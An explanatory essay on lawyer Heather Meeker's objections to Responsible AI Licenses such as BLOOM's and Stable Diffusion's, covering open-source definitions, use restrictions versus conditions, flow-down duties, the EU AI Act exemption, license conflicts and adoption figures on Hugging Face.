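# Heather Meeker's critique of responsible AI licenses

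## Heather Meeker and the licenses she criticizes

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are licenses for AI models, code or data that forbid a list of uses and require anyone who passes the material on to impose the same limits. The best-known ones otherwise let people use, change, share and sell the material freely. Heather Meeker, a US lawyer who specializes in open source licensing, criticizes them. *Open Source Software Licensing in Our Brave New World* (Meeker, 2023), a set of slides for corporate lawyers, classified the license of the image generator Stable Diffusion as an "ethical" license that is not open source. She made her fuller argument about ordinary software in *Good and not Evil*, a November 2019 blog essay, which argued that licenses with moral or political terms burden even upright users and do little to control anyone's behavior.

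### Meeker's career

Stanford Law School's 2026 biography, *Heather Meeker*, lists Meeker as a partner at Tech Law Partners, a firm that works on technology transactions, and a co-founder of Chinstrap Community, a resource center for founders and investors in commercial open source. She came to Tech Law Partners from O'Melveny & Myers, a much larger firm (O'Melveny, 2022). She was also an investor for several years. In December 2023 she was still a general partner at OSS Capital, a venture fund for young open source companies, but the 2026 biography does not list the fund.

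Meeker's *Open (Source) for Business*, a handbook on open source licensing for companies, is in its fourth edition. Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers, places her in its second band for technology law in California and quotes a description of her as "one of the luminaries on open-source software licensing."

Meeker was the primary drafter of the Elastic License 2.0 and belonged to the core drafting teams of the Mozilla Public License 2.0 and the PolyForm licenses. Of these, only the Mozilla license is open source. The Elastic License prohibits offering the software to others as a hosted service, and some PolyForm licenses allow only noncommercial use. Licensing lawyers call such terms field-of-use limits, meaning limits on the market, technology or kind of use that a license covers. Meeker (2023), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Source-Available Software Licenses, Featuring Heather Meeker*,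 defends these restricted licenses as a substitute for proprietary ones, since a company can publish its code under them and still protect the business that funds it. Her objection to ethical licenses must therefore be narrower than an objection to restricting use. She objects that they are presented as open and are meant to govern conduct.

### Licenses, conditions and weights

Copyright and patent law let an owner stop other people from copying a work or using an invention. A license permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, and the owner may limit that permission. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) sets out the academic case for responsible AI licenses (RAIL). It treats a license as a contract with four necessary parts: a licensor, a licensee, an identified piece of intellectual property, and restrictions, which may concern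 territory, time, payment or behavior.

A public license offers its terms to the whole world at once. The license text comes with the download, nobody negotiates it, and usually nobody clicks to accept it. Under the legal theory Meeker explains in her December 2023 guide, the license grants rights that users need, so a user who rejects the terms has no right to do what they wanted with the software.

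Meeker distinguishes conditions from use restrictions, which people often confuse. A condition attaches a duty to a permission. For example, some open source licenses require people who distribute a modified program to share its source code. A use restriction, which the RAIL literature also calls a behavioral-use clause, forbids using the licensed material for a stated purpose. In her account, open source licenses may contain conditions but not use restrictions.

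AI models fit awkwardly into a licensing system that lawyers built for software. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its output, which come from training on data rather than from a programmer. BLOOM, the language model for which the first RAIL model license was made, has 176 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model on their own computers. But in *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, a 2026 Stanford Law School interview, Meeker pointed out that a person who obtains the weights still cannot work out how the model operates by looking at them. How open the weights are therefore depends mostly on the rights the license grants.

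### How a RAIL license is built

*From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a post by the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, defines a RAIL license as one that restricts certain applications and requires at least the same restrictions in all downstream use and redistribution. BigScience, an open research collaboration on large multilingual language models, combined these two features with a generous grant of rights in its BLOOM license, dated May 19, 2022 (BigScience, 2022).

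The grant resembles that of a permissive open source license. Each contributor gives every user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce, sublicense and distribute the model and its derivatives, together with a patent license. Users may fine-tune the model and sell what they build from it. BigScience claims no rights in the model's output, but users are accountable for what they generate.

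Clause 5 then takes back the uses in an attachment, which has thirteen entries. They differ a good deal in kind:

- The first forbids any use that violates an applicable law or regulation, from local to international.
- The third forbids generating or spreading verifiably false information, but only where the purpose is to harm others.
- The eighth forbids fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights.
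- The twelfth forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation."

The ban on false information depends on the user's intent, but the medical ban applies regardless of intent, to a careful hospital as much as to a quack. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative's 2022 post about the successor to the BLOOM license, gives the user's intent and the model's technical limitations as two grounds for choosing a restriction. The medical ban makes most sense as a response to the model's technical limitations.

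The remaining element is flow-down, the duty to pass a license's restrictions on to everyone who receives the model or a derivative. Anyone who distributes BLOOM must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement governing its use, provide a copy of the license, and require their own users to comply. BigScience broadly defined the terms that trigger these duties. "Distribution" includes offering the model as an online service without releasing any file. "Derivatives" include a second model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly, a technique called distillation.

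The RAIL Initiative's FAQ gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a licensed model to run a commercial chatbot. The fine-tuned model is a derivative, so the restrictions also apply to the chatbot, and the company must include them in the commercial license it gives its customers, though it can choose the other terms. The initiative compares this to copyleft, the open source practice of requiring modified versions of a program to stay under the original license. The comparison is accurate about the mechanism, but RAIL licenses pass on prohibitions rather than the freedoms that copyleft passes on.

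### From the RAIL initiative to Stable Diffusion

The RAIL initiative began in 2019. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, which summarizes a webinar with several RAIL members, the founders were prompted partly by the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of Facebook data, and worried that developers were releasing AI without proper ethical thought. Their first licenses covered source code and finished software. With BLOOM in 2022, they and BigScience applied the restrictions to model weights and left the accompanying source code under ordinary open source terms.

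People kept asking whether BLOOM was open, which the name "RAIL" did not make clear. Two other recent models, OPT-175 and SEER, had licenses that also fitted the RAIL description but allowed only research use. The initiative responded with a naming scheme in which "Open" before "RAIL" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the material as they choose, provided they keep the use restrictions. Letters at the end show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models, and S for source code. An OpenRAIL-M license therefore lets anyone use, modify, redistribute, and sell a model, except for the forbidden uses.

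BigScience (2022) issued a general OpenRAIL-M license on August 18 so that developers of any model could adopt the BLOOM terms. The changes to those terms were small. One narrowed the ban on impersonating others to impersonation without consent and gave deepfakes as an example.

Stable Diffusion came out in the same month under a variant named CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. The RAIL initiative has described this variant once as an adaptation of the BLOOM license and once as an update of the general OpenRAIL-M, but those two are so alike that the difference matters little. The drafters dropped two of the thirteen restrictions, the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated and the ban on impersonation. The license for a widely used image generator therefore lacks the one clause that mentions deepfakes by name, although its clauses on harassment and harmful falsehoods could still cover many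 of them. Meeker calls this license "ML-RAIL," and her slides reproduce its eleven remaining restrictions.

### The case for binding terms

Contractor and colleagues first argue that ethical guidelines are weak. They cite a survey of 84 guidelines, most of which endorse much the same principles. Compliance is voluntary, and critics speak of "ethics washing," the appearance of ethical conduct without the substance. Legislation is binding, but it lags behind the technology. A worried developer can also withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with the full weights of its language model GPT-2, but then other researchers cannot check the work or build on it. Contractor and colleagues argue that a license lets a developer publish the model and still set limits that a court could enforce under existing law.

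To show that this could be done, they wrote license clauses based on existing documents. One principle of the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement on responsible AI, is that people should know when an AI system has made a decision about them, so the corresponding clause requires the licensee to tell them. They based other clauses on a model's known defects. A factsheet for an image-recognition model reported poor results in bad light and at low resolution, so they drafted a clause that prohibits using the model for law enforcement, security or surveillance.

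Contractor and colleagues expect much of the compliance to come without lawsuits. Companies already have lawyers review the license of any software their engineers want to use, and those lawyers would steer clear of forbidden uses to avoid litigation. This is plausible for a firm with a legal department, but it gives little reason to expect compliance from an anonymous person with a downloaded copy of the weights, and most of the attachment seems aimed at such people. Contractor and colleagues present licenses as a complement to legislation and warn that a licensor must be prepared to enforce the terms.

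The license of JSON, a common data format, ends with the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Meeker in 2019 and the RAIL proponents Contractor and colleagues in 2022 both observed that this breaks the open source definition, and that most users can persuade themselves they are not evil. Meeker treated the license as the best-known example of a class of licenses she thought mistaken. The RAIL proponents took the sentence as a warning about enforceability and went on to draft more specific clauses.

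### Meeker's statements in order

Meeker has never published a full-length critique of RAIL, so her position has to be pieced together from statements she made over seven years, most of them about other subjects.

- November 9, 2019: the essay *Good and not Evil*. Meeker coins the term "ethos licenses" for open source licenses with added terms meant to change users' behavior according to the licensor's political beliefs. Her examples concern labor law, vaccination, human rights and contracts with US immigration enforcement. The essay contains her full argument. It predates the BLOOM license by two and a half years and mentions neither AI nor RAIL.
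- April 14, 2023: the slides for corporate lawyers. Here Meeker addresses a RAIL license directly. She lists "ML-RAIL" beside several of the ethos licenses from 2019, notes that its "flow-down requirements are unclear," and raises two brief objections to ethical licensing in general, one about legal remedies and one about the permanence of license terms.
- June 8, 2023: a proposal for a standard of openness for model weights. Meeker (2023), in *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, wants to preserve the freedom to use a model for any purpose and leaves "ethical licensing" for others to develop. She does not name RAIL.
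- December 5, 2023: the guide to source-available licenses. Meeker sets out the difference between conditions and restrictions and describes how hard companies find it to control the use of software once they have approved it. The subject is commercial software, and AI does not come up.
- 2026: the Stanford interview, which Stanford Law School put online without a date, no later than early September. Meeker discusses open weights, company policy and regulation. She does not discuss RAIL by name.

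*AI weights are not open "source"* (Sijbrandij, 2023) sorts AI licenses into categories "with Heather Meeker's input," puts RAIL under "ethical" and calls the "Open" in OpenRAIL confusing. The wording is that of Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, so it is only evidence of a view Meeker may share. The web page for her handbook lists her updates since the fourth edition, which run into 2026. They deal mainly with court cases, and none of them are about RAIL.

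In the slides, Meeker placed the Stable Diffusion license in the same table as the licenses she had attacked in 2019, indicating that she saw them as one family. She did not reexamine which of the essay's arguments still apply when the license covers model weights, the drafters are an organized research community, and the text is a standard form that many developers can share.

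## Deciding whether a use-restricted model is open

Developers often call a model open even when its license restricts how people may use it. Meeker judges such licenses by the standards of open source software. The central standard is Freedom Zero, "the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose," which is the first of four freedoms in the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software. The others cover studying and changing a program, sharing copies, and sharing modified versions.

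*The Open Source Definition*, the ten criteria the Open Source Initiative applies to licenses, covers the same idea in several points. Point 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups. Point 6 bars a license from restricting use in a field of endeavor, and gives business and genetic research as examples. In *Source Available Scorecard*, a post she later updated, Meeker (2018) also cites points 8 and 10, which forbid tying a license to one product or technology. She complained that the definition was turning into a "holy text" after more than 20 years without an update, but she still found it concrete enough to distinguish open source from licenses that limit use.

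In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman defends Freedom Zero mainly by describing what would happen if many authors restricted use. An operating system combines hundreds of components, and if each author could ban uses they disliked, people would have to check many licenses before every task. Stallman imagines, for example, a program that may process any vegetable except spinach. This argument is weaker for AI models, because a user often downloads a single model and many developers use the same standard RAIL texts.

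### The Stable Diffusion license under this test

Meeker's April 2023 slides set out the four freedoms but do not examine the individual clauses of the Stable Diffusion license, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). The license's text supports her verdict that it is "ethical" but not open source, although parts of it would qualify.

| Part of the license | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
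| Paragraphs 2 and 3 | Grant everyone free copyright and patent licenses | Passes |
| Most of paragraph 4 | Requires distributors to include the license, mark changed files and keep copyright notices | Passes, since ordinary open source licenses have similar conditions |
| Paragraph 4(a) | Requires distributors to impose the use restrictions on recipients | Fails, because of the terms it passes on |
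| Paragraph 5 and Attachment A | Ban eleven kinds of use | Fails Freedom Zero and point 6 |
| Paragraph 6 | Applies the license's limits to uses of the output | Fails for the same reason |
| Paragraph 7 | Lets the licensor block violating uses remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version | Probably fails Freedom Zero, since users may want to keep an old version |

Attachment A's bans on medical advice and on generating information for law enforcement or asylum processes exclude whole fields of endeavor, which point 6 plainly forbids. Its bans on harassment and harmful falsehoods apply across fields, so they fall less clearly under point 6, but they still limit the purposes for which people may run the model. The attachment conflicts least with point 5 because it excludes no person or group by name, though its bans restrict a police force more than most users.

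Even the ban on breaking the law keeps a license from meeting the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* allows a license to remind users of export controls but not to make those controls part of its own terms. A user who breaks the law answers to the state either way, but if obeying the law is a license term, the user may also have to answer to the licensor.

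Meeker's verdict applied a software definition to models, although the same slides state that models are not software and that nobody had yet defined open AI in the generic sense. The Open Source Initiative has since published an Open Source AI Definition. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that, under this definition, the terms for a model's weights must assure the freedom to use, study, modify and share them. Volunteers who tested the definition on existing models found that BLOOM and StarCoder2, which both have RAIL licenses, would probably pass if their legal terms changed. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) likewise concludes that the definition is incompatible with RAIL terms.

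The Open Source Initiative does not think the new definition is always necessary. It rejected the license of Meta's Llama 3 models in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* using only Freedom Zero and points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, the same test Meeker uses.

### Conditions and restrictions

Open source licenses also contain rules, some of them demanding. Meeker separates acceptable rules from unacceptable ones by distinguishing a condition, which attaches a duty to a permission, from a restriction, which bans a use. Her 2019 essay illustrates the distinction with two of the ethos licenses.

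The Anti-996 License is named after a work schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. It requires licensees to obey local labor law or, where there is no enforceable law, international labor standards. Meeker considered it properly written as a condition and thought it came closest of her examples to meeting the Open Source Definition. Some people still doubted that it complied, perhaps because its conditions have nothing to do with using or copying the software. Nobody submitted it to the Open Source Initiative, so the question remained unresolved.

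The anti-ICE license barred any organization that contracted with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and it named sixteen, including Microsoft and Northeastern University. A developer applied it to Lerna, a tool for JavaScript projects, but the project soon withdrew it. Meeker called the ban a clear violation of Freedom Zero.

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who worked with Meeker on other licenses, argues in his 2019 reply to the essay, *Heather Meeker on "Ethos Licensing"*, that any condition can be reworded as a restriction. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license, lets people distribute modified programs if they also provide the source code. Mitchell rewords this as a ban on distributing modified copies "without source code and a GPL license." He adds that "condition" is a legal term but "restriction" is not, and that lawyers use "covenant" for a promise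 whose breach leads to a contract claim. In his view, open source advocates call a rule a condition if they like it and a restriction if they don't.

Mitchell is right about the wording, and Meeker's own examples support his point. The general part of the anti-ICE license could be reworded as "if you use this software, you must not contract with ICE," which has the same form as the Anti-996 duty to obey labor law. Only the list of named organizations can't easily be reworded this way. RAIL drafters have made this change themselves. The license of BigCode, the research project behind StarCoder2, makes compliance with its use restrictions "a condition to the grants," but its ban on generating malware is as absolute as before.

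The GPL and RAIL licenses still differ in substance. Under the GPL, a weapons manufacturer may distribute a modified program if it supplies the source code, because the license does not restrict what the program is used for. The Stable Diffusion license bans using the model for medical advice, and a hospital cannot meet any condition that would permit it. Some RAIL terms, however, are conditions that a user can meet. The Stable Diffusion license bans fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, but the BigCode license allows them, outside fields such as law enforcement, if the user discloses that a machine made them.

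This version of the distinction has limits too. Selling a modified program while keeping its source secret is also a purpose, and the GPL rules it out. Defenders usually reply that Freedom Zero protects running a program, not distributing it. But Mitchell points out that the Affero GPL, a stricter relative, imposes copyleft duties on some people who only run a modified program as an online service, though they can still run it for any purpose if they offer the source. The Anti-996 License would pass by the same reasoning, so anyone who wants to exclude it must also require that a license's duties concern the software. Freedom Zero and that extra requirement then determine which licenses count as open, and the words "condition" and "restriction" add little.

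### Open weights and ethical weights

In June 2023, Meeker and Joseph Jacks, the founder of OSS Capital, proposed a separate definition of openness for model weights. The project's description, Open Weights, starts from the difference between weights and source code. A programmer can read source code, understand it and fix its errors, but nobody can do that with weights, so the freedoms to study and modify do not carry over easily. The description goes too far in suggesting that modifying weights may be functionally impossible, since developers routinely fine-tune models and RAIL licenses expressly allow it.

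The proposed definition of open weights keeps Freedom Zero and the ban on discrimination, so a RAIL model would not qualify. It leaves out privacy, human rights and the clearing of rights in training data. Meeker explained that users and developers needed a definition soon, and these subjects would take time to settle. The project description adds that licensing terms do not handle them easily. She invited others to write their own standards for ethical licensing and to take part in making laws on the proper use of AI. Her 2019 essay had dismissed ethos licensing as "a publicity stunt," but by 2023 she was willing to let others develop ethical licenses as long as the definition of open weights excluded them.

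Later that month, Sijbrandij published his five categories of AI license, made with Meeker's input:

- Proprietary: nobody may use the material without the owner's explicit permission.
- Collaborator: approved groups may use it noncommercially under a nondisclosure agreement, as with Meta's first LLaMA model.
- Available: anyone may download it, but only for noncommercial use.
- Ethical: commercial use is allowed, but the license restricts behavior or fields of endeavor.
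- Open: the license meets the Open Source Definition.

Sijbrandij proposed calling models under RAIL licenses "Ethical Weights" and renaming OpenRAIL-M "EthicalRAIL-M." He wanted to prevent "open washing," the practice of calling restricted material open. The new name has its own problem, because his ethical category covers any license that permits commercial use but restricts a field of endeavor. That would include a license that barred only competing cloud services, even though the purpose of such a license would be to protect the licensor's revenue.

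### Meeker's own restricted licenses

Meeker has helped write licenses that fail her test. She coordinated the drafting of the Commons Clause, an addition to open source licenses that stops people from selling the software, and she worked on the PolyForm licenses. Like the Stable Diffusion license, PolyForm Noncommercial breaches Freedom Zero.

Meeker's scorecard gives "No" as the answer to whether responsible AI licenses are open source. She consistently calls them source-available, meaning that the source code is public but its use is limited. The PolyForm Project's *What is PolyForm?* also states that its licenses are neither open source nor free software. OpenRAIL, by contrast, has "Open" in its name.

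The label does not fully explain her hostility in 2019. Her essay urged developers not to "trample Freedom Zero," and a noncommercial license does that whatever it is called. Her later guide to source-available licenses suggests a practical difference. Meeker notes that a user who needs to do something the license forbids can probably buy permission, because the companies behind those licenses usually want to make money. A RAIL licensor who bans a use on principle has no obvious reason to sell permission, and if a model has many contributors, it may be unclear whom to ask. This difference affects convenience, but it does not make PolyForm any more open than RAIL.

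### Should "open" allow for ethical limits?

RAIL proponents argued for a broader meaning of "open" in a webinar that the Open Source Initiative hosted while it was working on its AI definition. The panel included Danish Contractor and Daniel McDuff, who had set out the academic case for RAIL. According to the session's proposal, openness is a core value for innovation but does not address the harm people can do with AI through negligence or malice. The proposal also raised the question of whether a definition made for software was adequate for AI systems, whose data, models and code have different properties. Some people preferred to keep the term "open source" for models without such restrictions and call restricted ones "responsible source."

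In juliaferraioli's thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, on the initiative's forum, other researchers rejected the choice between open and closed and proposed measuring openness by degrees. They suggested that the RAIL license of BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, should count toward its openness or at least not against it. The initiative's results give some support to a graded measure. Mixtral, which has a permissive Apache license, failed the volunteers' check, while BLOOM probably needed only new license terms to pass. A researcher who wants to know how a model was made may learn more from BLOOM than from Mixtral, despite BLOOM's license.

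In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) observed that cutting-edge developers were adopting licenses with use rules and believed such rules could be good. Their choice shows that many developers do not consider Freedom Zero essential, but it does not change what the Open Source Definition requires.

The Free Software Foundation took the hardest line, declaring in its April 2026 blog post *RAIL: Nonfree and unethical* that any software license denying users their freedom is unethical by definition. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes further passages, in which the foundation objects that RAIL licenses do not require developers to release what users need to control their computing, such as the training data, configuration settings and source code. Permissive open source licenses do not require this either,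 so it is a poor reason to single out RAIL. BLOOM's near pass also shows that a RAIL model can come with much of this material. Meeker's position is narrower, since she objects to calling RAIL licenses "open" but does not call them unethical.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

In the EU, whether a model counts as open affects its developer's legal duties. The AI Act exempts some providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from certain duties if they release the models under a free and open-source license. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and may not charge for the model. Models that the act classes as posing systemic risk do not qualify. Qualifying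 providers need not draw up technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Paragraph 80 of the guidelines allows no limits on use except those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms, which would exclude every RAIL license. Paragraph 84, however, permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission requires these terms to be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception to paragraph 80.

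A RAIL license might therefore qualify for the exemption even though it is not open source by Meeker's test. The duty to pass its restrictions on does not necessarily disqualify it, since under the recitals of the EU AI Act a license may require users to keep comparable distribution terms. A noncommercial license such as PolyForm Noncommercial would not qualify, because the guidelines say that limiting use to noncommercial purposes disqualifies a license.

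Much would depend on the individual restrictions. A ban on exploiting minors fits the Commission's description well. A ban on disparaging people is harder to see as proportionate, as is a ban on all medical advice, even from careful providers. BigCode's version has a better chance because it bans only medical advice intended to replace a professional's. The guidelines do not specify whether one excessive restriction would disqualify the whole license, and they do not bind the EU's courts. A developer who wants the exemption would be safer with a short list of narrow restrictions than with the standard attachment.

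## Complying with the restrictions and passing them on

Suppose a company takes a text model under the general OpenRAIL-M license, fine-tunes it to explain laboratory results to patients, and sells the product to hospitals. The company pays nothing for the model, but it has to check its product against the thirteen restrictions, write them into its contracts, monitor how hospitals use the product, and review the terms of any other model it adds. Meeker objects to this kind of work mostly in her 2019 essay, and in two short remarks in her 2023 slides.

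### Reading the restrictions

Most of the restrictions in BigScience's license are no obstacle. The company does not intend to harass anyone, and it can disclose that a machine wrote each explanation by adding a line at the end. But the ban on medical advice and "medical results interpretation" seems to rule out the product, because telling a patient that a high potassium value may point to a kidney problem is interpreting a result. The company could argue that a product that only defines the terms on the lab report does not interpret results, but hospitals would have less use for it. Having a doctor check every text would not help, because the ban has no exception for supervised use.

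Other entries cause less obvious trouble. Entry (d) forbids generating personal information "that can be used to harm an individual," whatever the user's purpose. That wording covers a letter that names a patient and explains a positive HIV test, though it is very unlikely that the drafters intended this. Entry (k) covers any use that has the effect of discriminating on legally protected grounds, so the company would need to find out whether its explanations are worse for some groups of patients. Entry (a) makes compliance with every applicable law a license term, including the rules on medical devices and health privacy.

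In 2019, Meeker argued that ethos licenses are often vague, and that checking compliance is a significant burden "even if the user is morally upstanding." One of her examples was the Hippocratic License, which bars uses that knowingly endanger people's well-being in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She doubted that any lawyer could responsibly tell a client whether it complied. The RAIL list is more specific, and a lawyer could tell the company fairly clearly that it does not comply with the medical ban. Meeker's complaint fits entries (d) and (k) better, where a lawyer can only estimate the risk.

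Luis Villa, an open source lawyer, assessed the RAIL licenses for corporate users in a post on the software company Sonar's website soon after Stable Diffusion came out. He pointed out that criminal and product liability laws typically run to hundreds of pages, and that a one-page version will forbid both too much and too little. He expected the harassment ban to have almost no effect, because serial harassers do not read license agreements, but he thought the medical ban would have some, because hospitals and device makers have large compliance teams.

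Villa's prediction supports Meeker's view that the burden falls on well-meaning users, but some of that burden is intended. If a model gives unreliable medical advice, even a careful hospital should not rely on it. The burden is harder to justify when a product is safe, because under the license the company has no way to prove this and gain an exemption.

Even RAIL proponents have described the medical ban inaccurately. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) lists a medical clause from the BigScience license and summarizes it as exempting use overseen by a medical professional. The license contains no such exemption, so a company that relied on the summary could violate the license.

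Mitchell replied to Meeker in 2019 that lawyers are not certain about the older licenses either. The GPL borrowed the term "derivative work" from copyright law, and nobody knows exactly what it means for software. Even medium-sized organizations cannot be sure what software their developers use, so he doubted that lawyers could certify full compliance with the GPL. Lawyers feel more certain about the older licenses because they know them well, but he thought this should not count against new ones.

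Mitchell is right that the GPL leaves legal doubts, but a company can resolve them more easily than doubts about entry (k). The GPL doubts mostly concern what the company does with code when it distributes a program, and it can often avoid the problem by publishing its source code. To comply with entry (k), the company would have to study what happens to patients.

### Writing the restrictions into hospital contracts

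RAIL-M licenses keep their restrictions in an attachment that each project can change. If the company finds a similar model whose attachment allows medical use under a doctor's supervision, it must pass the remaining restrictions on to the hospitals.

Under paragraph 4(a), the company must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any contract or license that sets terms for using or sharing the model or a derivative. It must also tell later users that the restrictions apply. Under paragraph 5, it must require all of its users to comply with that paragraph.

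Meeker's 2023 slides do not explain why she found the Stable Diffusion license's flow-down requirements unclear. In a January 2023 post about the general OpenRAIL-M license, which has the same flow-down clause, Mitchell had already identified several gaps:

- Paragraph 4(a) obliges a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable, but not to enforce them.
- The words "by You" may belong to "enforceable," which would mean that the company must be able to enforce the restrictions. They may also belong to "included," which would leave open who can enforce them.
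- Paragraph 5 does not say that users must "agree" to the terms, the word that would tell a lawyer that a contract is required.
- To "require" users to comply could mean warning violators, threatening to sue them or actually suing them. Mitchell thought he could argue it both ways.

The company can close some of these gaps itself by copying the attachment into each contract, having the hospital expressly agree to it, supplying the license text and reserving the right to suspend service. But it still won't know whether it must act against a hospital that breaks the terms, or whether the original licensor could do so directly.

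The company also has to decide who counts as a user. A patient who reads a printed letter probably doesn't, but one who types questions into the hospital's chatbot probably does, because the license defines "You" to include people who use the model in an end-use application, such as a chatbot. The hospital's website terms would then need to include the restrictions too. Villa considered the duty to pass on the restrictions reasonable but hard to draft enforceably, given the many user interfaces and legal systems involved. The RAIL initiative supplies sample wording for this purpose.

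### Keeping track of use

After the sale, a hospital's billing office might try the product on patient records to predict who will commit insurance fraud. Predicting fraud is one of the examples in the attachment's last entry, on law enforcement and the administration of justice.

In her December 2023 guide to source-available software, Meeker reported that many organizations say it is very hard to control how staff use software once it has been approved. Vendors of proprietary software developed tools that count users and servers, but she knew of none that could check a limit such as "non-production use only." Companies therefore need policies and people to apply them.

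She was writing about commercial limits inside a single firm. The hospital case is harder because the restriction depends on the user's purpose, and the user works for a customer. If the company hosts the model, it can limit the product to laboratory reports and, where privacy law allows, review the logs. If it gives the hospital the weights, it has to rely on the hospital's promises.

Paragraph 7 also requires users to keep the model up to date. Villa called it "in some ways the most radical clause in the license," since it gives an outside party some control over a company's running systems. He also noted that the license has no rule for updates that block a function a downstream developer has added. For the hospital product, a new version of the base model would require repeating the fine-tuning and testing.

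### Combining models under different terms

The company next wants to add a second model that translates its explanations into other languages. A model under the permissive Apache 2.0 license would cause little difficulty, but other licenses might:

- **Another RAIL license.** Villa asked whether each version of the attachment is in effect a separate license, and whether developers can mix or chain models with different ones. McDuff and colleagues think the result will most likely have to meet the stricter set of restrictions. If the translation model carries the original medical ban, the company would lose the benefit of its supervised-use exception.
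- **The GPL.** The GPL prohibits adding conditions of one's own, so a developer who builds on GPL material may be unable to use an OpenRAIL license. Meeker raised the same problem in 2019 about the Anti-996 License.
- **The Llama 3 license.** Meta's license prohibits using the model's output to improve any other large language model, as Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in slides for a conference talk. The company could not train its own model on such translations.

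Merging the weights of two models produces a single derivative of both, which must satisfy both licenses. If the models instead run one after the other, each stays under its own license, though the hospital still has to follow both sets of terms.

Meeker predicted in 2019 that ethos licensing would produce "a crazy quilt of incompatible, possibly unenforceable, and often vague restrictions." *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, which Duan and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, supports her prediction of incompatibility. They reviewed the clauses of the most widely used licenses, looked for legal risks in repositories, and mapped how models derive from one another on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Half of the links in their map were fine-tunes, 33% adapters (small add-ons to a model),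 10% compressed versions and 4% merges.

They found three kinds of noncompliance. Some developers publish models under licenses meant for software or creative works. Others break copyleft terms or combine inconsistent ones. The rest combine parts whose licenses conflict. A machine-written review by Conference Intel gives the talk's main result as "more than half of qualified models suffer from license conflicts," but it does not explain which models qualified or how many of the conflicts involved RAIL.

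Duan and colleagues do not blame use restrictions as such. They propose ModelGo, a new family of standard model licenses that includes a "Responsible AI" license.

### When the reasons for a restriction disappear

In 2019, Meeker also argued that ethos licenses address passing political issues, but their terms remain in force. A ban on supplying ICE would still apply after the agency changed its policies, and a license promoting vaccination might outlast vaccines. She generalized the point in her 2023 slides: "Ethics are not consistent over time and cultures, but license terms are forever."

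Some RAIL restrictions will age better than others. The ban on exploiting minors is unlikely to become outdated, and the ban on breaking the law changes as the law does. Cultural differences matter more for the ban on discrimination, because countries protect different characteristics, so the same product could comply in one country and not in another.

The argument is strongest against restrictions based on a model's technical limits. If the drafters banned medical uses because the models of 2022 were unreliable, the ban would still apply to a fine-tuned version that was as accurate as a specialist, since every derivative must keep at least the original restrictions.

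Mitchell agreed that nobody can write terms that work forever. He proposed giving up "now and forever" licensing and building in ways to correct the terms later. OpenRAIL-M provides for updates to the model but not to the license. Each contributor also grants rights separately, so relaxing the terms might require everyone's consent. Meeker had warned that licensors cannot count on restating their terms later, because they will eventually die. An organization that maintained the license could solve that problem.

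However, a licensor who can revise the terms to drop a restriction may also be able to add one after a hospital has come to depend on the product. Letting existing users choose between the old and new terms would avoid this risk.

### Did anyone adopt these licenses?

Meeker thought the most likely result of ethos licensing was that "no one will adopt software under such licenses," because most users would find the burden greater than the benefit. This largely came true for the software licenses she was discussing. In her 2023 slides, she wrote "None?" in the column for software under the Anti-996 and Vaccine licenses.

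RAIL licenses, by contrast, became more common for AI models. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then RAIL accounted for 24.0% of the repositories that declared a license, second to Apache at 38.1%, though it ranked fourth by downloads. In *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), the Critical Science Reading Group counted 77,022 OpenRAIL models in June 2025, compared with 288,171 under Apache 2.0.

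RAIL's share of models in June 2025 (about 4%) is not comparable with the earlier 24%, because the June 2025 total of about 1.8 million includes models with no license. Comparing RAIL with Apache avoids this problem. RAIL kept growing, but Apache grew much faster, so the number of RAIL repositories for every 100 Apache ones fell from about 63 in January 2024 to about 27 in June 2025.

RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) has the most recent ranking. The industry analyst firm scanned about 2.9 million models that May and found that almost 70% had no license. Among the rest, OpenRAIL came third, behind Apache and the permissive MIT license. Apache had about 2.5 times as many models as MIT, so OpenRAIL had at most about 40% as many as Apache.

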